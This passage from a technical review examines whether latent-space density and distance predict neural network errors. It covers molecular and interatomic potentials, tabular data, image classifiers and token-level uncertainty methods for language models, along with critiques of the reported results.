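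The gap between input distance and latent distance was larger for another network, trained on 5% of a set of 134,000 small organic molecules. Large errors were as common at small input distances as at large ones, but they became more common as latent distance grew. Training had therefore made distance more informative about error. *A hybrid framework for improving uncertainty quantification*, which concerns networks that predict a molecule's properties from its structure, adds that latent distance is meaningful when the network has extracted the features that matter for the task.

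A distance isn't in units of energy, so Janet and colleagues converted it into an error bar. They assumed that the error at latent distance d follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance

σ₁² + d · σ₂²

and chose σ₁ and σ₂ to fit the errors on about 20 of the test complexes. The table shows how often the actual errors fell within the resulting error bars.

| Source of the error bar | Within one standard deviation | Beyond two |
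|---|---|---|
| Ideal bell curve | 68% | 5% |
| Latent distance | 77% | 8% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 44% | 23% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 37% | 34% |

This comparison favours latent distance partly because the researchers fitted its error bars to unfamiliar complexes but left the ensemble's spread unadjusted. Widening the ensemble's error bars by a constant factor would also have covered more of the errors. Such scaling doesn't change how a score ranks the errors, and by that measure latent distance correlated with the errors about as strongly as the ensemble and dropout did.

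For the organic molecules, however, latent distance was better at finding a set of very reliable predictions. With the average error limited to 3.5 kcal/mol, selecting by latent distance could keep more than 4,200 molecules, while selecting by ensemble disagreement could keep only 74. Rescaling the scores wouldn't change this result either. The 4,200 molecules were only about 3% of the test set.

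Latent distance can catch some large errors and miss others, as two metal complexes show. For an iron complex, the network was wrong by 33 kcal/mol. Latent distance gave a standard deviation of 17.2, while the ensemble gave only 4.3. For a manganese complex, the network was wrong by 32 kcal/mol, but the complex lay close to the training data in latent space, so latent distance gave a standard deviation of 9.4, near the bottom of its range of 8 to 24. The ensemble's standard deviation was even lower, at 2.5.

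### Forces between atoms

Most of the later tests in this field concern *interatomic potentials*, networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. A simulation uses these forces to move the atoms a tiny step, then repeats this, often millions of times. If the simulation drifts into arrangements that the network predicts badly, molecules can fall apart or atoms can collide in ways that would never happen in reality.

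Zhu, Batzner and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Learning Interatomic Potentials*, fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the final features of each atom. They trained networks on 100 arrangements of one drug-like molecule at 300 kelvin and tested them at up to 1,200 kelvin, where the molecule bends into more varied shapes. Low density predicted the error on each atom about as well as disagreement among ten networks, with roughly a tenth of the computation. But they describe both measures' correlations with error as modest. To catch nearly all the large errors with few false alarms, they would have had to redo the quantum-mechanical calculation for most of the arrangements.

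How well density works seems to depend on how unfamiliar the test data are. Tan, Urata and colleagues (2023), in *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials*, compared a Gaussian mixture with ensembles and two other methods on three datasets. When the test arrangements came from the same simulations as the training data, the mixture had the worst average on every measure, though the differences were within the margin of error. But the mixture and the ensemble ranked errors best for ammonia, where the training data were 78 low-energy shapes and the test energies were up to 20 times higher.

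Tan and colleagues also used each score to choose new training examples for ammonia. After two rounds, the share of simulations that stayed physically plausible rose from 33% to 85% with the mixture, and by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points with the other methods. But only the ensemble correctly predicted the energy the molecule needs to turn inside out. They conclude that ensembles are still the most reliable choice overall.

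The newest test uses much larger models. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) grouped the training atoms of each chemical element into clusters and measured a new atom's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. They divided this distance by the cluster's threshold to get a *grade*, and a grade above 1 means the atom lies outside the training region. They set the thresholds from the training distances, without using prediction errors.

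They trained three networks on 30,000 structures and tested them on similar structures and on a different collection. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the error in the predicted force on each atom. They averaged every score over an atom's neighbours because the neighbours influence the force on it.

| Score | Similar structures | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Distance in the last hidden layer | 0.33 | 0.59 |
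| Distance in a wider set of features | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Distance in the wider features, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three networks | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Disagreement did clearly better than any distance, and its correlations were even higher without the averaging, at 0.72 and 0.85. But it requires running three networks, while the distance adds only a few per cent to the computation needed for one.

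The last hidden layer did worst, which Lysogorskiy and colleagues attribute to feature collapse. In their network, everything in that layer depends on 17 numbers. The surroundings of an atom with N neighbours can vary in 3N − 3 independent ways, which is more than 17 once there are seven neighbours, so different arrangements can have the same features.

They chose the rescaled features for their final method, although the unscaled ones ranked errors slightly better. For all six elements they tried, the unscaled features shrank towards zero when they pulled a crystal's atoms apart. Zero lies within the range of the training data, so a crystal that was coming apart could look like the data the model was trained on. Even in a field where distance and error are related, the features that rank errors best aren't necessarily the best for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

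Errors inside and outside the training region differed much more than these correlations suggest. When the same method was applied to a larger model and tested on the different collection, the average force error was 0.123 electronvolts per ångström for atoms inside the region and 8.4 for those outside, nearly 70 times as high. A few extreme arrangements with huge errors contributed heavily to the second figure. On a benchmark for discovering new materials, most structures resembled the training data, and discarding the one-fifth with grades above 1 reduced the average energy error by only 8%, from 17.7 to 16.3 millielectronvolts per atom.

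### Distance between whole tables

The correlation is even stronger for tables. In *TABMF*, Kamel, Atienza and colleagues (2026) trained networks to turn an entire labelled table into a single vector, and to give similar vectors to random samples from the same table and dissimilar vectors to samples from different tables. They used nine prediction tasks, such as whether a patient will return to hospital, each with one test set that resembles the training data and one that doesn't. For each task, they compared the distance between the two test sets' vectors with the drop in accuracy from the first set to the second.

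The rank correlation was 0.933 for one version of their method and 0.917 for another. A set of hand-designed statistics about each table reached 0.733. With nine tasks, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / 720

where d is the difference between a task's two ranks. A value of 0.933 means that Σd² is 8, which four swaps between neighbouring tasks would produce. The uncertainty is considerable: an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 0.99. The three smallest accuracy drops also lie between 1.9 and 2.6 percentage points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Kamel and colleagues themselves decline to conclude from so few tasks that one method is better than another.

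This result supports the claim about latent density less than the high correlation suggests. It concerns distances between datasets, so it can't indicate which rows a model will get wrong. The drop in accuracy is an average over many published models, whereas Postels and colleagues require a score that depends on the model in use. Most importantly, the vectors are computed from labels as well as inputs, so they can reflect a change in the relation between the two, which no density of inputs could reveal. But this requires labels for the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the model's accuracy directly.

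### Why these results may differ from those on images

The energy of a group of atoms usually changes smoothly as the atoms move, so these tasks come closer than classification to meeting the smoothness condition under which distance limits error. Janet and colleagues warn that latent distance could fail for properties with many sudden jumps.

Regression error is also continuous, so it grows as a predicted energy drifts from the true value, whereas a classifier's score can drift without causing an error as long as the correct class still scores highest. Density can still be useful for classification. Janet and colleagues found that misclassified images of handwritten digits and clothing also had larger latent distances than correctly classified ones.

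Another difference is noise. Tan and colleagues point out that quantum-mechanical calculations produce training data with almost no random error. Few of the model's errors should therefore be aleatoric, which density isn't meant to detect. There are also fewer alternatives to density in regression, because an ordinary regression network outputs a number without a confidence, and the usual alternative is an ensemble, which takes a lot of compute.

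Averaging over groups also makes the relation between density and error look stronger. Suppose one part of the error follows density and has a variance of 1, while the rest is unrelated to density and has a variance of 9. The correlation between density and error is then 0.32 for single inputs. Averaging over groups of 100 inputs with the same density shrinks the variance of the unrelated part to 0.09 and raises the correlation to 0.96. The R² values for crystals and the accuracy drops for tables are both group results, so they can't be compared directly with an AUROC for individual images.

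The range of the test data also matters. For the larger model of Lysogorskiy and colleagues, the rank correlation between grade and error was 0.64 on the different collection, but only 0.29 on structures similar to its training data. They suggest that a wider range of grades partly explains such differences. Range can't be the whole explanation, though, because the tests on damaged photographs also covered images from intact to badly degraded.

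A cleaner comparison would keep the same materials and change only what the model predicts, for example from a crystal's energy to whether it is stable. The materials-discovery benchmark includes this stability question. As Lysogorskiy and colleagues discarded more structures with high grades, the model found a larger share of the stable materials than in random selections of the same size. But the materials it called stable were no more likely to be stable.

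## Adding a record of where the model was right

Latent density depends on where the reference examples lie, but not on whether the model got them right. Researchers can usually check this by comparing the model's answers with the known ones. Several research groups have added this information, and their results suggest an intermediate view, in which closeness to reference examples predicts a correct answer if one also knows how the model did on those examples.

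### Counting neighbours whose labels agree

The simplest addition is to count how many of an input's nearest training examples have the label the model predicts for it. As the first section reported, Ramalho and Miranda found that this count predicted an ImageNet classifier's errors better than the average distance to those examples did.

Unlike density, the count responds to changes in the output layer. In the two-class example, nearly all the neighbours of (2, 1) have the right-hand label, which the model also predicts. Reversing the output layer changes the prediction but not the neighbours' labels, so agreement drops from almost 100% to almost zero while the density stays the same. If the true labels change, the count reflects this only after someone relabels the reference examples. The count also doesn't measure distance. The nearest neighbours of (2, 4) all lie well below that point,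 but their labels still agree with the prediction.

Ramalho and Miranda therefore trained a small network to combine the two kinds of information:

1. They stored the latent representation and label of every training image.
2. For each training image, they looked up the ten nearest others and noted whether each one's label matched the classifier's prediction.
3. They gave the small network the neighbours' representations, these matches and the classifier's confidence, and trained it to predict whether the classifier was right.

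The method doesn't require unfamiliar images, but the classifier must still make some mistakes on its training data. The table gives AUROCs for detecting errors on two altered versions of ImageNet, and for separating correctly classified images from images of classes that were not in its training data.

| Score | Errors on newly collected photographs | Errors on damaged photographs | Unknown classes |
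|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to neighbours | 0.781 | 0.826 | 0.816 |
| Label agreement | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.826 | 0.848 | 0.818 |
| Small network | 0.845 | 0.862 | 0.846 |

Distance does relatively better as the images become stranger. It trails confidence by 0.072 on ordinary validation images, but by only 0.002 on unknown classes. The small network beats confidence in every case, but by at most 0.03.

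### A separate density for each kind of mistake

A single count can't show why a prediction is doubtful. *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) sorts doubtful inputs by cause, using a *confusion density matrix*. Where an ordinary confusion matrix counts how often a classifier mistakes each class for another, this one contains a latent density for each such combination.

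They first sort a labelled validation set into groups. The group C(a→b) contains the examples of class a that the classifier assigned to class b. For a new input x with latent representation g(x), each entry of the matrix is a kernel density estimate over one group:

P_ab(x) = (1 / |C(a→b)|) · Σ κ(g(x), g(x̃)), summed over the examples x̃ in C(a→b)

Here κ is the kernel, which is large when two representations are close. If the classifier assigns x to class ĉ, three scores follow:

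- The *out-of-distribution score* is one divided by the density of the whole training set at x. An input counts as OOD if its density is lower than that of every training example.
- The *boundary score* is the sum of P_cc(x) over all classes c other than ĉ. It is high when x lies among examples that the classifier correctly assigned to a different class.
- The *misclassification score* is the sum of P_cĉ(x) over the same classes. It is high when x lies among examples that the classifier wrongly assigned to ĉ.

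Suppose the classifier reads a digit as a 9. A high boundary score means that the digit resembles, for example, 4s that the classifier read correctly. A high misclassification score means that it resembles 4s that the classifier misread as 9s, and the same digit can score high on both.

An artificial example shows what the third score adds. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier on two interlocking half-moons and added a small cluster of points on the wrong side of each. The training data included these clusters, so new points there would pass a plain density check. But the classifier got the clusters wrong, because no straight line can put them on the correct side without misplacing many other points. The misclassification score flagged both clusters.

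They also tested the scores on Dirty-MNIST with pictures of clothing added. The OOD score flagged all the clothing without a false alarm. The misclassification score caught 93% of the classifier's errors on held-out digits, and 92% of the predictions it flagged were wrong.

That second figure depends on the share of errors in the test set, which was half. The two figures imply that the score flagged about 8% of correct predictions. If the classifier were wrong 5% of the time, then at the same rates only 37% of flagged predictions would be errors.

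The misclassification score is also not a probability of error, because each group's density is divided by the group's size. Suppose the classifier has correctly recognised 990 nines and misread 10 fours as nines, and half of each group lies close to x. The two densities are equal, but only 5 of the 500 nearby examples are errors. Sun and colleagues compensate by setting the threshold so that the score flags as many validation examples as the classifier got wrong.

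Sun and colleagues write that the density of the training data "need only measure how close the example x is to the training data". The validation labels provide the information about failures on familiar data.

### Predicting the error itself

DEUP, the method of Lahlou and colleagues, trains a second model to predict how large the first model's loss will be. It estimates excess risk, the part of the expected loss that a better predictor could avoid. With a fixed training set, the method works as follows:

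1. Train the main model.
2. Compute its loss on each example of a held-out validation set.
3. Train an *error predictor* e(x) on these losses.
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the aleatoric uncertainty: u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

The error predictor can use the input x, the log density of the training data at x, the disagreement between several plausible models, and whether x was in the training set. Lahlou and colleagues define the density over inputs, so their results are only indirect evidence about latent density.

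In a laboratory, researchers can estimate a(x) by repeating a measurement and computing the variance of the results. Suppose the predicted squared error is 5 for one compound and 3 for another, and repeated measurements have variances of 4 and 0.5. The excess risks are then 1 and 2.5. Collecting more data would be more useful for the second compound, but the prediction for the first is likely to be further from the next measurement. Excess risk therefore helps researchers choose what to measure next, while the total predicted error is the relevant quantity for deciding whether to rely on a prediction. When Lahlou and colleagues had no estimate of the noise, as with images, they set a(x) to zero.

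For the image test, the researchers needed examples of errors on unfamiliar inputs without using outside data, so they trained temporary networks on eight of CIFAR-10's ten classes at a time and treated the other two as unfamiliar. They trained the error predictor on the resulting losses and tested it on house numbers from SVHN. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the loss of an 18-layer network.

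| Score | Rank correlation with loss |
|---|---|
| Low density, used directly | 0.305 |
| Variance of a Gaussian-process model, used directly | 0.378 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.381 |
| Error predictor with the image only | 0.352 |
| Error predictor with density and the training-set marker | 0.403 |
| Error predictor with density, variance and the marker | 0.426 |

Density predicted loss much better once the error predictor had learned how it related to past losses. All the test images were new, so the marker had the same value for each and couldn't affect their ranking. If the error predictor had learned only that loss falls as density rises, it would have ranked the images as density alone did, and the correlation would have stayed at 0.305. The improvement suggests that loss did not always fall as density rose, unless the density estimates differed between the two measurements.

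The test is weaker evidence about right and wrong answers than it seems, because the correct target for every house number is "none of the ten classes". The loss on each image depends only on how much probability the network gives to those classes, so anyone who knew that the image was a house number could compute it from the network's outputs. The correlations measure how well a score identifies the house numbers on which the network is most confidently wrong. Lahlou and colleagues also report that DEUP tracked errors better than the rival methods on every kind of damage they applied to CIFAR-10 images, which the network could classify correctly.

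### Language models

Density methods had a poor record with language models until recently. A language model writes its response one token at a time, and each of its layers produces a vector for every token. Earlier methods averaged these vectors over the whole response and measured the Mahalanobis distance of the average from a reference set. This worked for detecting unfamiliar inputs but not for judging responses. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that such scores usually ranked responses about as well as chance or worse. The exception was a set of maths problems, where the scores were informative but no better than the probability the model gave to its own response.

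Averaging token vectors may be part of the problem, because unusual tokens can cancel out. Suppose a response has two tokens whose vectors lie three standard deviations from the centre in opposite directions. Their average lies at the centre, so its distance is zero, even though each token's squared distance is 9. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore compute each token's distance first and then average the distances.

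Choosing the reference set was harder. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is its training data. A language model's pretraining data is enormous and usually secret. Even if researchers had it, an input's closeness to it might not indicate that the model will do well, because the model may perform badly on some of the tasks in that data. Training data drawn from millions of web pages also contains plenty of errors.

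Vazhentsev and colleagues build a reference set from the model's own successes instead:

1. They collect prompts with known answers and let the model respond.
2. They keep only the good responses. For short answers, multiple-choice questions and maths problems, the response must match the known answer exactly. For longer texts, it must score above 0.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether one text is factually consistent with another.
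3. At each layer, they compute the mean and covariance of the token vectors in these responses.
4. For a new response, they compute each token's Mahalanobis distance at each layer and average over the tokens.

A variant uses a relative distance, which is a response's distance from the good responses minus its distance from a *background set* of the model's good and bad responses to general prompts. Suppose one response has a distance of 50 from the good responses and 45 from the background set, while another has distances of 60 and 70. Their relative distances are 5 and −10, so the variant ranks the second response higher even though it is farther from the good responses. For Gaussian distributions, the relative distance is equivalent to a ratio of two densities, up to scaling and a constant.

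The most informative layer varies between tasks, so Vazhentsev and colleagues combine the layers with a linear regression. They fit the means and covariances on one part of the training prompts and compute distances for the model's responses to the remaining prompts. They then use principal component analysis to reduce each response's distances across all layers to ten numbers, and train the regression to predict the response's quality from those numbers. Finally, they refit the means and covariances on all the training prompts. They can also add the model's probability for its response as an eleventh input to the regression.

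The regression uses the record of successes and failures a second time. It may give some combinations of layers a negative weight, so that a larger distance counts in a response's favour. The final score is therefore no longer a density and may not measure closeness.

### Filtered and raw reference sets

Before the regression, Vazhentsev and colleagues made the comparison that comes closest to testing the dispute directly. They computed token-level distances with both the filtered reference set and a "raw" one that kept all the model's responses. The model, layers, prompts and formula were the same. If closeness to familiar data were enough to predict a good response, removing the bad responses should make little difference.

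They evaluated the scores with the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is computed by discarding responses from most to least uncertain and tracking the average quality of the rest. A random order gives 0 and a perfect order gives 1. A negative value means that the score tends to rank better responses as more uncertain.

The filtered distances did consistently better. The improvement was largest on MedQUAD, a set of medical questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Filtering raised the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on these datasets, a large gain given that the final method's ratios on them range from about 0.35 to 0.7. Distance from the model's good outputs was therefore much more informative than distance from all its outputs.

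Filtering may have helped partly because the good responses share a topic or format that the model handles well, rather than because the model represents correct answers differently. A filter can also be too strict: on MedQUAD, a threshold of 0.3 worked better than 0.1, which let in wrong answers, or 0.8, which excluded right ones. Because even the raw set is not the model's training data, the experiment tests whether a record of success improves a density, but not how well the density of pretraining data would have done.

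### Results on eleven datasets

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the full method on two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The table gives the rejection ratio for the model's own probability, the regression on relative distances, and that regression with probability added. Quality means accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU, and AlignScore for the rest.

| Dataset | Llama: probability | Llama: distances | Llama: both | Gemma: probability | Gemma: distances | Gemma: both |
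|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| SamSum (chat summaries) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| PubMedQA (biomedical questions) | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
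| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| GSM8k (maths problems) | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

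Distances help most where the model's own probability is a poor guide, as with medical questions and XSum. For short factual answers, probability already works well and distances alone do worse. Combining the two beat probability alone on eight of the eleven datasets with each model, though sometimes only slightly. The combination also had a better average rank across all tasks than the twelve other methods compared. It added about 8% to the computing time, whereas methods that compare several sampled responses added 315% to 700%.

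On MMLU, the benefit depended heavily on the model. Llama's probability scored 0.41, and adding distances doubled this. Gemma's scored 0.78, and adding distances lowered it slightly.

The record of successes also has to come from similar tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues repeated some of the tests after training on every dataset except the one being tested. With Llama, the combined score fell from 0.35 to 0.12 on TruthfulQA and from 0.58 to 0.30 on MedQUAD, below the model's plain probability on both. A more cautious combination, which uses probability alone for responses close to the good ones and mixes in the distance score only for the others, had the best average rank in this test.

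### Distance from correct solutions to the same problem

In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) narrowed the reference set further, to correct solutions of a single problem. They used problem templates from mathematics, finance and engineering. A template fixes the reasoning but leaves the names and numbers open, so all its variants have the same solution steps. For each template, they collected a model's responses to 200 variants it had solved. They then averaged the token vectors of its response to a new variant, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and measured the Mahalanobis distance of this average from those of the 200 correct responses.

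Each subject had 100 templates, with 1,000 variants generated from each. The table gives the AUROC for identifying wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | Mathematics | Finance | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the response | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Distance to the tenth-nearest correct response | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Edit distance to the closest correct response | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
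| Mahalanobis distance to correct responses | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigns to its own words. It did slightly worse than guessing here, while the latent distance did much better. Averaging the token vectors may be less harmful here because correct responses to the same template are so similar.

But edit distance scored within 0.04 of the Mahalanobis distance in all three subjects. It counts the tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one response into another, and doesn't use latent representations. Most of the signal was therefore visible in the text, since a response that skips a step or goes off course looks different from 200 correct ones.

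Mondorf and colleagues also used the distance to search for variants that the model would get wrong. They repeatedly changed the names and numbers in a problem, each time keeping the versions whose responses lay farthest from the correct ones. After six rounds, the model's median accuracy on the remaining maths variants was zero. Across all the variants explored, the largest Qwen 2.5 model (72 billion parameters) was 9.0% less accurate than on the original problems, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen variants. Selecting for distance reliably led to errors, at least within one template. The method can't judge the answer to a new question, because it needs 200 variants of that question with known answers.

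### What hidden states add to confidence

A score based on latent representations may predict errors well and still be of little use if the model's output already contains the same information. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states (the model's internal activations) add. They first built a strong error predictor from everything except the hidden states: the prompt, the text and format of the answer, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated responses. They then added a classifier trained on the hidden states and recorded how much the AUROC rose.

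In one task, the models had to recall standard identifiers for cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist. The other task consisted of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Without hidden states | Hidden states alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
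| Llama 3.1 8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

Hidden states alone predicted invented identifiers very well but added almost nothing to the other predictor, partly because it was already close to perfect. They added more on multiple-choice questions, but Llama's gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039 when the predictor was given the model's full response instead of only the option it had chosen.

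Li, Ma and Wang trained linear classifiers on the hidden states rather than computing a density. A density reduces the same vector to a single number, so it may well add less, although it can capture curved patterns that linear classifiers would miss. Their results still show why even a high AUROC for density alone can't establish that density is useful to someone who already has the model's output.

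A record of only successes may also be insufficient. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in latent space that separates right answers from wrong ones. They tested one direction from the representation of a question alone to that of the question with its correct answer, and another from incorrect answers to correct ones. On science questions with four options, a small Qwen model was right 41% of the time when the most probable answer was chosen. Choosing the answer farthest along the first direction reduced this to 35%, while using the second raised it to 61%. The first direction mostly reflected whether an answer was present, right or wrong.

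With 50 labelled questions, the second direction separated correct from incorrect answers at an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for probability. But the test supplied the incorrect answers, so this measures whether the model can recognise a false answer, not whether its own mistakes can be detected. The direction also depended on the task. Directions from science questions and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles in most models. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among a model's own free-form answers to trivia questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 36.0% to 35.3%.

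These experiments used only open language models from 2024 or earlier, with at most 72 billion parameters. The results may not hold for the much more capable models now in use.

### Support for the original claim, or a concession

Supporters of the original claim can argue that these methods apply it properly. An image classifier gets nearly all its training images right, so its training set is already a record of successes. A language model's pretraining data isn't such a record, so these methods create one by filtering for examples the model got right. On this reading, low density was always meant to indicate distance from what the model can do, and the language model experiments confirm that this distance predicts errors.

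The comparison with SAPLMA, an earlier method, gives this reading some support. SAPLMA trains a small neural network to judge responses directly from the vectors of a middle layer, with the same kind of correctness labels. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the regression on distances alone beat SAPLMA on eight of the eleven datasets with Llama, by the quality measures in the table above. If the labels alone explained the regression's performance, measuring distances first should not have helped.

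The opposing view is that anyone who adds labels has accepted the sceptics' argument that density can't reveal errors because it depends on neither the model's answers nor the true ones. Each of these methods adds the true answers, and the gain from filtering came entirely from that information, since nothing else changed. The advantage over SAPLMA is also unreliable. With Gemma, the distances did better on only five of the eleven datasets, and they used every layer while SAPLMA used one. The method has also lost much of its original appeal, because it now needs hundreds of marked answers from similar tasks.

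The first answer works especially poorly for image classifiers. If their training sets already serve as records of success, density alone should have ranked their errors well. In tests on damaged photographs by Postels and colleagues, it did no better overall than softmax entropy. Guérin and colleagues also removed the few misclassified training images from the reference set of a similar monitor, which helped only slightly. The concession therefore fits more of the evidence, though density remains one way to summarise how close an input lies to past successes. To find out how good a summary it is, one could give a distance-based method and an ordinary classifier the same layers and labels, and compare them on tasks neither has seen.
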